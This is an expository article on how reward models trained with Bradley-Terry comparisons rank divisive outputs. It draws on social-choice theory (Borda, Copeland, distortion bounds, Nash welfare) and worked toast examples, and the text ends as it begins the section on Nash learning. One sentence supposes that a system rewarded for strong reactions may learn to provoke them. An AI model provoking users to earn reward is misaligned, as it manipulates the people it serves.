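# Preference intensity and divisive outputs in reward models trained on people who disagree

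## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what preference intensity means

A reward model takes a request and an AI system's answer, and returns one number that predicts how much people would like that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can pick the better of two answers, so developers collect many such choices and fit the reward model to them.

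A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but usually not how strongly. This omission does little harm when everyone wants roughly the same thing, but people often want different things, and a few may love an answer that the rest find mildly annoying. Economists and voting theorists have argued for more than a century about whether collective decisions should take strength of feeling into account, and whether anyone can measure it. The argument now applies to training AI systems, because a rule for combining many people's choices into one score is also a rule for settling their disagreements, whether or not its designers think of it that way.

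### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on example requests and responses until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Second, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model on those choices. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose procedure became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the third step.

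RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, they also use a program to check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Two sensible people can disagree about these without either being mistaken.

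The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the chance that output $y_1$ beats output $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. An answer that scores 7 on one prompt therefore wasn't necessarily liked more than an answer that scores 4 on another.

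Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison, in which someone chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the penalty (or loss) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the chosen output 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13. Training lowers the average penalty across the dataset, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Each comparison enters that average in the same form, whether the rejected output outraged the annotator or the annotator chose almost at random.

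The formula assumes that each output has one true score and that people's choices scatter around it because their judgments are noisy. This assumption is tolerable when annotators share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, but it fits badly when they want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments made under particular instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when annotators differ, the Bradley-Terry assumption is also a social-choice assumption, meaning one about how to combine several people's wishes into one decision. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, implicitly contains the same score differences, and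 the survey concludes that it inherits the same problem.

In the last step of RLHF, developers don't let the language model chase the score without limit. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a language model that pursues it too hard can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text. So developers maximize the score minus a charge for drifting away from the starting point:

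$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the less influence the reward has.

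### Order and size

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates one thing above another. This information is ordinal, meaning that it gives the order in which a person ranks two outputs but not how much they differ in value to that person. Cardinal information gives both. Preference intensity is the size of this difference in value, $|u(y_1) - u(y_2)|$, where $u(y)$ is the value, or utility, that the person gets from output $y$.

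Economists once assumed that amounts of pleasure explained people's decisions. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure these amounts and that social scientists should study only the order of people's preferences. In the 1930s, economists went further and tried to remove cardinal utility, which represents the size of preferences as well as their order, from the subject. Meanwhile, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had found a way to represent the size of preferences using choices between gambles. The resulting numbers lie on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius. The zero and the unit are conventions, but differences between values can be meaningfully compared.

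A machine-learning engineer might want to know how strong people's preferences are because some decisions depend on it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between an action that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe and another that is reliably mediocre. The choice depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, and how much worse the catastrophe is, which can't be learned from the order in which people rank the three. Preference strength also helps a reward model generalize. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, the model can infer that they prefer B to C without anyone having to ask them.

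*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which the Bradley-Terry formula fails to capture how much an improvement matters. In one pair of answers, the only difference is that one contains an obvious spelling error. In another pair, both answers respond to a health question, but one is accurate and the other is dangerously wrong. Nearly everyone will choose the better answer in both cases, so the win rates are nearly the same and the formula assigns the two improvements equal importance. The paper considers a single developer who must trade off improvements on different prompts, but the same information is missing when the trade-off is between people.

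Sometimes the information did exist at an earlier stage. Annotators often mark their choices on a graded scale. Anthropic's early RLHF work used one with eight points, running from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second. The usual practice, Lambert reports, is to reduce such marks to a winner and a loser before training, and Anthropic did so too. (Other ways of getting at intensity range from timing people's responses to asking what they would pay.)

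### Three toasts for a retirement party

In an invented example, 100 people read three draft toasts for a colleague's retirement and give each one a value from 0 to 10. Toast D is irreverent, S is conventional and F is flat.

| Toast | Value to 40 readers | Value to the other 60 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (irreverent) | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| S (conventional) | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| F (flat) | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

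Average utility, which economists and philosophers also call utilitarian welfare, is the mean value that people get from an output. D has the highest average utility of the three outputs, but 60 of the 100 readers prefer S to D, and the same 60 prefer even the flat toast to D.

Each reader's scores describe how that reader would choose between gambles. Each of the 40 enthusiasts scores F at 4, S at 5 and D at 10, so they should be indifferent between getting S for certain and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of D and a five-in-six chance of F. Averaging across readers also requires that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. The table assumes this, because no gamble that a single person accepts or refuses can establish it.

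Counting intensity can also work against bold writing. Suppose a fourth toast, H, is cruel, and the only alternative is S. Of 100 readers, 60 find H funny and value it at 6, compared with 5 for S. The other 40, who perhaps see themselves in the joke, value H at 0. H would win a vote, with 60% of the comparisons, but its average utility is only 3.6, so someone who counted intensity would reject it. Anyone who supports counting intensity because it protects bold writing has to accept that it will sometimes reject bold writing that a majority enjoys.

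What would a Bradley-Terry reward model make of these toasts? Fit it to one pair at a time, and suppose that every reader always picks the toast he or she values more. S beats D with 60% of the choices, so the fitted score of S exceeds that of D by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. H beats S with 60% as well, so H gets the same lead over S. But in average utility S trails D by 0.8, and H trails S by 1.4. The oddest pair is S and F. All 100 readers prefer S, each by a single point, and because the choices are unanimous the penalty keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, without end. In practice something else in the training has to stop it. A single point of value that everyone agrees on thus produces a far larger gap in score than S and D get, although 40 readers see five points between those two. What the gap tracks is how lopsided the vote was. (With more than two outputs in play,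 the ranking follows each one's Borda score, the average share of comparisons it wins.)

The last step of RLHF can then magnify a modest gap in scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution of the objective above. The tuned model's probability of writing an output is proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score. Suppose the starting model writes only S and D, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model writes S 60% of the time, which matches the split among readers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of S over D rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, so the model writes S 98% of the time, even though 40% of readers strongly prefer D.

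### Divisive outputs and polarizing effects

Toast D is a divisive output, meaning that its value differs widely between people. Halpern and colleagues call such outputs polarizing responses. The standard deviation of D's values is 3.4. The maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5, which occurs when half the readers are at each end. For S and F, the standard deviation is zero.

A divisive output does not necessarily have a polarizing effect, which is a change that moves people's attitudes further apart. The distinction comes from research on public opinion. *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) separated polarization as a state, the extent to which opinions on an issue are opposed, from polarization as a process, the growth of that opposition over time. A divisive toast may make some guests laugh and others wince without changing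 anyone's attitudes. A chatbot that tells each user that the user's own politics are right might please nearly everybody, and so not be divisive, while moving its users' attitudes further apart. Evidence that people disagree about an output is therefore not evidence that it will polarize them.

### Should strength of preference count?

The argument for counting preference intensity starts from what is at stake for each person. Replacing S with D gives 40 readers 5 points each and takes 2 points from each of the other 60, for a total gain of 200 and a total loss of 120. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more serious example. A company's chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions and learns from customer feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an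 American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes most users slightly better off, but it does much greater harm to the students who needed the grant to see how they could afford college. The paper calls income "hidden context" because it affected every judgment but was not recorded in the data given to the reward model. The majority reported its preferences honestly, but the method had no way to record that the minority's preferences mattered more to them.

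It is also reasonable for a developer to want answers that nearly everyone can accept. One chatbot may serve millions of people who have little say in how it speaks, and the 60 readers who dislike D can complain that they get a toast worth 3 so that others can have one worth 10. The numbers behind the case for D are also open to doubt, since people's scales may not be comparable, anyone who knows that strong feelings count has a reason to exaggerate, and a system trained to earn strong reactions may learn to provoke them. Even if the numbers were perfect, people could disagree about how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an output worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two have the same average utility, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first because it penalizes leaving some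 people with little. For the toasts, Nash welfare expressed as a geometric mean is 5 for S and 4.86 for D, so a developer who trusted every figure in the table could still serve the conventional toast. Calculating Nash welfare requires knowing the 10s and the 3s, just as calculating the average does.

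## How a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks divisive outputs

A reward model gives each output a single score and uses it in every comparison. For the three toasts, no set of scores can exactly match the readers' preferences in all three pairs. Of the 100 readers, 60 prefer S to D and 60 prefer F to D, so a pair-by-pair fit would put S and F each 0.41 above D. That would make S and F equal, but all 100 readers prefer S to F. Where a divisive output ranks therefore depends on how the fitting procedure spreads the unavoidable errors across the pairs.

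### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Suppose that developers collect unlimited comparisons, sample every pair of outputs equally often, and let each output take any score at all. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer output $y$ to output $z$. The average penalty is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

Each time $y$ wins a comparison, training pushes its score up by the probability that the model had given to a loss. Each time $y$ loses, training pushes its score down by the probability that the model had given to a win. At the best fit these pushes cancel for every output, which gives the first-order condition:

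$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] \;=\; \text{Borda}(y)$$

On the left is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and on the right is the average win rate that $y$ actually has. (Here $z$ ranges over all the candidates including $y$, and a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as a tie, which adds the same half-win to both sides.)

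Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the predicted average win rate of an output with score $t$. This function is the same for every output, and it rises with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. The condition above is equivalent to $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, so whichever of two outputs has the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score. The ranking stays the same if developers add a small penalty on large scores, a common way to keep the fit stable. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, the actual and predicted win rates differ by a small multiple of the output's score.

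S wins 60% of its comparisons with D and all of its comparisons with F, so its Borda score is 0.80. D wins 40% of its comparisons with each of the others and scores 0.40. F wins 60% against D and none against S, and scores 0.30. These scores leave out each toast's tie with itself, which doesn't affect the order. With S fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about −1.24 for D and −1.55 for F.

| Pair | Readers who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
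|---|---|---|
| S against D | 60% | 78% |
| S against F | 100% | 82% |
| D against F | 40% | 58% |

The model's averages are correct for all three toasts, but its prediction for every pair is off by 18 points. It scores D above F, although 60% of readers prefer F. It also scores S 1.24 above D, three times the gap it would learn if annotators compared only those two, even though readers' preferences haven't changed.

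Fitting S and F alone gave no finite gap between them, but including D gives one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives Lester Ford's 1957 condition for finite scores. For any division of the candidates into two groups, some candidate in each group must have beaten one in the other. F sometimes beats D, and D sometimes beats S, so the condition holds.

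### From chess players to chatbots

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 for ranking chess players, along with an algorithm for fitting it, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recounts. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Zermelo's paper and through several later rediscoveries, all of which assumed that the true win probabilities followed the formula. They find the ranking theorem in nearly its present form in Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. The title refers to the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the theorem for RLHF, where the outputs are the candidates and the annotators are the voters.

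Ranking by average results is natural for a chess tournament. Hamilton and colleagues explain that a player's total wins contain everything in the results that bears on the player's rating. If Anna beats Boris, Boris beats Clara and Clara beats Anna, reversing all three results changes nobody's total, so it changes nobody's rating. A player who beats the champion and then loses to a beginner has probably had one good day and one bad one. But an output may have a mixed record because two groups of people want different things, and the totals discard the pattern of wins and losses that might have shown this.

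*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the theorem's Borda result requires unrestricted reward functions. A real reward model can't set each score freely, because it is a neural network that scores every output with the same parameters. The paper also notes that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can't reproduce Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues report that such a reward can even rank two outputs in the wrong order when every annotator agrees about them, because other comparisons have more influence on the shared weights. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a tendency in real systems, but it can't predict how a particular chatbot will rank two answers.

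Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the tendency in a simulation where the outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an output below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 up, half the people valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Average utility therefore equaled the output's number throughout, but the Borda score dropped from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinion split. A divisive output with an average utility of 0.8 had the same Borda score as one that everyone valued at 0.35. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

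### What happens to strong feelings

The same paper proves an identity that explains the drop. To compute a Borda score, one can go through the opponents and count the people who prefer $y$ to each. One can also go through the people and count the opponents that each person likes less than $y$. The total is the same, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i\big(u_i(y)\big)\big]$$

where $u_i(y)$ is the value of $y$ to person $i$, and $F_i(v)$ is the share of the candidates that person $i$ values below $v$, with ties counting half. In statistical terms, $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of that person's utilities. Average utility takes the mean of the values as they are, while a Borda score takes it after each value has passed through its owner's $F_i$.

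The 40 readers who love D value D, S and F at 10, 5 and 4. If we again leave out self-comparisons, $F_i$ turns these values into 1, ½ and 0. The five-point gap between D and S then counts as much as the one-point gap between S and F. The result would be the same if these readers valued D at 6 or at 1,000. For the other 60 readers, S becomes 1, F becomes ½ and D becomes 0. D's average over all 100 readers is therefore 0.40.

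With many candidates, a person's values may roughly follow a bell curve, and $F_i$ is then S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If a person's value for an output rises from average to one standard deviation above average, the output overtakes 34% of the other candidates. A rise from two standard deviations to three overtakes only 2%. $F_i$ compresses strong dislike in the same way, which also favours outputs that a few people can't stand.

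In the college-admissions example, this compression is why low-income students don't get information about the Pell Grant. Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's users come from high-income families, and that mentioning the grant lowers each one's utility by one point. Mentioning it raises average utility if each low-income student gains more than four points. But a reply that mentions the grant wins 20% of its comparisons with an otherwise identical reply that doesn't, whether those students gain five points or five hundred.

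Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always get their full weight. Their remedy, a reward model that predicts a spread of scores, leaves open how much extreme preferences should count.

They also give a condition under which the fitted order matches average utility. It concerns how far each person's utility for an output departs from that output's average. If these departures have the same distribution for every output and are independent across outputs, and if small differences in average utility can change the outcome of some comparisons, then the output with the higher average is more likely to beat any third output, so it gets the higher Borda score. Errors of judgment about similar outputs might satisfy this condition. A mixture of divisive and uncontroversial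 outputs can't, because the departures are large for an output like D and zero for one like S. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover comparisons between divisive and uncontroversial outputs, which are the ones that matter here, and comparisons alone can't reveal average utility in general.

A divisive output can lose even when a majority prefers it to each alternative. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value output $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value output $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values output $c$ at 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities also prefer $a$ to $b$, $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $c$, so majority preference and average utility give the same ranking. But $a$ wins only 60% of its comparisons. The reward model ranks $b$ first because $b$ wins 40% against $a$ and 90% against $c$, an average of 65%.

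### Which outputs enter the comparisons

The ranking does reflect intensity to some extent. D finished above F, although most readers prefer F, because the 40 enthusiasts put D two places above F, for a total of 80 places, while the other 60 readers put F only one place above D, for a total of 60. Here the places are a fair guide to strength of feeling, since the enthusiasts prefer D by six points and the others prefer F by only one.

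Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, uses this to defend the rule. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective choice assumes that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin objects that this condition forbids any use of intensity. If someone ranks a third option between $x$ and $y$, an observer who cannot tell the options apart in advance should expect a larger gap between $x$ and $y$ than if the third option came above or below both. Maskin therefore relaxes the condition so that the group's ranking can also depend on how many options each person places between the two, and proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the relaxed condition and a few others that nearly every voting rule meets.

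The inference is rough. It fails for S and D, because the 60 readers who put S two places above D see a gap of only two points, while the 40 who put D one place above S see a gap of five. It also assumes there is no prior reason to expect certain options to fall between others. That assumption is fair for an election rule that must work for candidates nobody has thought of yet, but much less plausible for a language model that generates its own candidates and may produce six versions of one joke.

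Two additions to the set of toasts show how much the choice of candidates matters. In the first, annotators also see three weaker irreverent toasts, which the 40 enthusiasts value at 8 and the other 60 annotators value at 2. In the second, they instead see three near-copies of D and pick at random between any two versions of D.

| Candidates | Borda score of D | Borda score of S | Borda score of F |
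|---|---|---|---|
| D, S and F | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| With three weaker irreverent toasts | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| With three near-copies of D | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Each person's opinion of D, S and F is the same in every row. Adding the weaker toasts moves D to first place because everyone prefers D to them. Adding the near-copies of D moves it to last of the three, because a toast wins only half of its comparisons with its own copies.

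Language models tend to answer a request in only a few ways, so a set of sampled answers may contain essentially the same answer many times in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding such near-duplicates can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. They propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight that the answer would have had alone. They tested this on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators, and the added duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. To use the method, someone has to choose how to measure the closeness of two answers. A measure that counts all irreverent toasts as near-copies would give different rewards from one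 that counts each joke as new.

### Replacing split votes with a majority label

The Borda result also assumes that the training data keep the split in people's votes, but Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner, treating the disagreement as noise. A 60–40 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous choice, and the reward model follows Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majorities they win. S wins two, F wins one and D wins none, so D falls below F even though D is worth 1.8 points more on average.

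*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) presents majority labels as an improvement. With them, an output that beats every other output head to head always gets the top score, which Borda's rule doesn't guarantee. Output $a$ in the example above would move from second place to first. Majority labels thus help a divisive output if a majority prefers it and hurt it otherwise, however strongly its supporters feel.

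According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), standard RLHF already agrees with pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This offers limited reassurance, because the majority on each pair is then just that evaluator's choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that both Borda and Copeland scores can be calculated from the shares of people who prefer each output to each other output, so developers who keep the split votes could learn those shares first and decide later how to combine them. But among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, Borda's is the only one whose scores can be calculated from these shares. For example, the number of people who would put a given output first can't be calculated from them.

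### How tuning magnifies the gap

A chatbot may still write D even if the reward model ranks it second. If tuning fully achieves its objective, the last step of RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds of S over D by $e^{(r(S)-r(D))/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fitted gap between S and D is now 1.24. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of S grow by a factor of about 3.5, so a model that began by writing the two equally often would write D 22% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 240,000, and the same model would almost never write D.

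When annotators compared only S and D, the factor at $\beta = 0.1$ was about 58. Adding the flat toast, F, to the comparisons multiplies the odds against D by about another 4,000, even though F is nobody's favourite and the tuned model will hardly ever write it.

The starting model still matters when the penalty is heavy. If it produced D a hundred times as often as S, then at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model would produce D about 29 times as often. With a light penalty, the tuned model keeps very little of the starting model's variety. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse, in which a tuned model concentrates on a few high-reward outputs even though the reward would support a wider range.

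### Bland outputs or good compromises?

Critics of Borda's rule have long complained that it favours candidates everybody finds tolerable over candidates who inspire both devotion and hostility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this complaint to chatbots. It suggests that if a model's answers feel like "the safe average", the cause may be partly the loss function and not only deliberate safety training.

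The rule's defenders describe the same behaviour as finding a compromise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the following example as counterintuitive. Two people out of five rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 head-to-head votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five prefer blue to everything else. But red is a sensible compromise, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people.

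The cruel toast, H, is a better example for defending the reward model's ranking. H beats S in a direct vote, and majority labels would put H first. But with F also among the candidates, S has a Borda score of 0.70 and H has 0.60, so the reward model ranks S above H, as average utility does.

So Borda's rule protects readers from H, but the same arithmetic also counts against D. Suppose a share $p$ of readers rank a toast first and everyone else ranks it last, in a field with S and F, where all readers prefer S to F. The toast's Borda score is $p$, and the score of S is $1 - p/2$, so the toast wins only if $p$ is more than two-thirds. Under majority labels, it would need only more than half. The higher threshold is a reasonable safeguard when the remaining readers would be humiliated, but it can also reject a toast that most readers rank first when the rest would merely have preferred a different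 joke. The threshold is the same for H and D, even though readers who dislike H lose five points if it replaces S and readers who dislike D lose two.

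## What comparisons alone cannot reveal about how much people care

The toast examples so far assume that every reader always picks the toast they value more. Real annotators sometimes choose inconsistently, and probably do so more often when two outputs are close in value to them. If so, how consistently a person chooses is a clue to how much they care, and developers could in principle use it.

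### One person's noisy choices

Suppose that each reader chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with his or her own utilities in place of a shared score:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2)]\big)$$

Utilities now run from 0 to 1, so ten points on the toast scale become 1. The choice sharpness $\eta$ sets how reliably a person picks the output with higher utility. At $\eta = 5$, someone choosing between the best possible output and the worst picks the best 99.3% of the time. When the utilities differ by only 0.1, the same person picks the better output 62% of the time.

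Each of the 40 enthusiasts values D five points above S, and would pick D 92% of the time at this sharpness. Anyone who watched one of them make this choice many times could estimate the five-point gap from how often they picked D. The logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.924/0.076)$, is 2.5, and dividing by $\eta$ gives 0.5, which is five points. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that with enough such choices from one person, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers all of that person's utilities, apart from the arbitrary zero. The observer has to know $\eta$, since a very consistent chooser may care a great deal or may just be careful. The person also has to decide afresh each time, because repeating a remembered answer adds no information.

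Some inconsistency in readers' choices even helps D. When readers always choose the output they prefer, D wins 40% of its comparisons with S. At $\eta = 5$ it wins 53%. The enthusiasts still choose it nearly every time, and the other 60 readers, who prefer S by only two points, choose D 27% of the time. D also wins 61% of its comparisons with F, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would rank D first. At $\eta = 10$, when readers are more consistent, D's share against S drops to 47% and S ranks first again.

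### What pooling loses

Developers rarely have a long record of one person's choices. They usually have many comparisons from many people, often without names attached, from which they can estimate the average of everyone's choice probabilities. Because the logistic function is curved, these probabilities don't rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. At $\eta = 5$, a gap of 1 raises a person's chance of picking the better output 49 points above a coin toss, while a gap of 0.1 raises it 12 points. The larger gap is ten times the size but has only about four times the effect, and developers can't tell from the average whether strong or weak preferences produced it.

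Here are three groups of readers comparing D with S at $\eta = 5$. The first is the familiar one.

| Readers | Share of comparisons D wins | Average advantage of D over S, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% prefer D by 5 points, 60% prefer S by 2 | 53.1% | +0.8 |
| Everyone prefers D by 0.25 | 53.1% | +0.25 |
| 80% prefer D by 1.35, 20% prefer S by 10 | 53.1% | −0.92 |

A million more comparisons would estimate the 53.1% more precisely but would not distinguish the three rows. In the last row, S is the better toast by average utility. Halpern and colleagues generalize this argument. Unless the function that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates and differ in average utility, even when there are only two outputs. If the function is a straight line, the average choice probability reveals the average utility difference.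 Gölz and colleagues mention a voting model with this property, in which each person votes for one option with probability equal to their utility for it, so an option's vote total is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues consider people who always choose the output they value more. They prove that any deterministic method for turning anonymous comparisons into scores will, for some population, rank the outputs differently from average utility, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. The toast example shows why. If the 40 enthusiasts valued D at 6 instead of 10, every comparison would have the same result, but D's average would fall from 5.8 to 4.2, below S's 5.0. Because the comparisons are the same, the method has to give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for one of them.

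*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization fails in the same way. When people differ, the average difference in reward between two outputs no longer determines how likely people are to choose each one, so a method that fits their choices fits something other than the average reward difference.

### How much average utility can be lost?

An impossibility result leaves open whether the loss is large or trivial. Researchers measure it by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers:

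$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_y \text{average utility of } y}{\text{average utility of what } f \text{ chooses}}$$

If a method picks S for the original 100 readers, the ratio for that population is 5.8/5.0, or 1.16. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, given unlimited comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues construct a population for which every method restricted to one comparison per person fails. The possible outputs are $a$ and many others. At $\eta = 5$, let 19.9% of users value $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80.1% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When $a$ is compared with another output, members of the minority pick it 99.3% of the time and members of the majority 37.8% of the time. Weighted by group size, these rates contribute 19.8 and 30.2 percentage points, so $a$ wins half its comparisons. Nobody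 has any preference among the other outputs, so comparisons between them also split evenly.

Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.199 and that of every other output is 0.080, about two and a half times less. The comparisons would look the same if some other output were the special one. A method can only guess, and with 100 outputs it guesses right 1% of the time. As the list gets longer and the majority's mild preference gets milder, the ratio approaches

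$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee less distortion than this. The expression equals the slope of the logistic curve at its centre divided by its average slope between 0 and $\eta$, so it measures how far the curve bends. For small $\eta$ the curve is nearly straight and the bound is close to 1. The more reliably people choose, the less their pooled choices reveal about intensity. (Very unreliable people have a drawback of their own, which is that developers need far more comparisons to see any signal.)

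For a Bradley-Terry reward model with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the tuned model always writes the output with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above, which grows like $\eta^2$. Their formulas give these values:

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking the best output over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Distortion of the Borda rule |
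|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$ when the tuned model must stay close to the starting model. In their example, nearly everyone loves output R, and annotators see R constantly, but the starting model almost never writes it and tuning can't change the model enough to fix that. This leaves P, which the large majority values at $1/\eta$, and Q, which a tiny minority values at 1 and everyone else at 0. Almost all the evidence about P and Q comes from comparisons with R, which both nearly always lose. Q loses slightly less often because the minority values it so highly, so it gets the higher reward and the tuned model writes Q. At $\eta = 5$, P has about three times Q's average utility, and at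 $\eta = 10$, about 220 times.

This seems unlikely to happen at such a scale with real annotators. At $\eta = 10$, Q wins about one in 2,000 of its comparisons with R and P about one in 2,900, so the result depends on the logistic formula being accurate for choices that people almost never make. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and the outputs that the starting model writes. In a representative case of RLHF with clipped rewards, distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequencies in these two sets. A hundredfold mismatch makes $B$ about 4.6. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible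 rate up to a constant. Developers who draw the compared outputs from the model they are about to tune should therefore get close to this rate.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach drops the score altogether. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two language models. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose answer people are more likely to prefer. The aim is a model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

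$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

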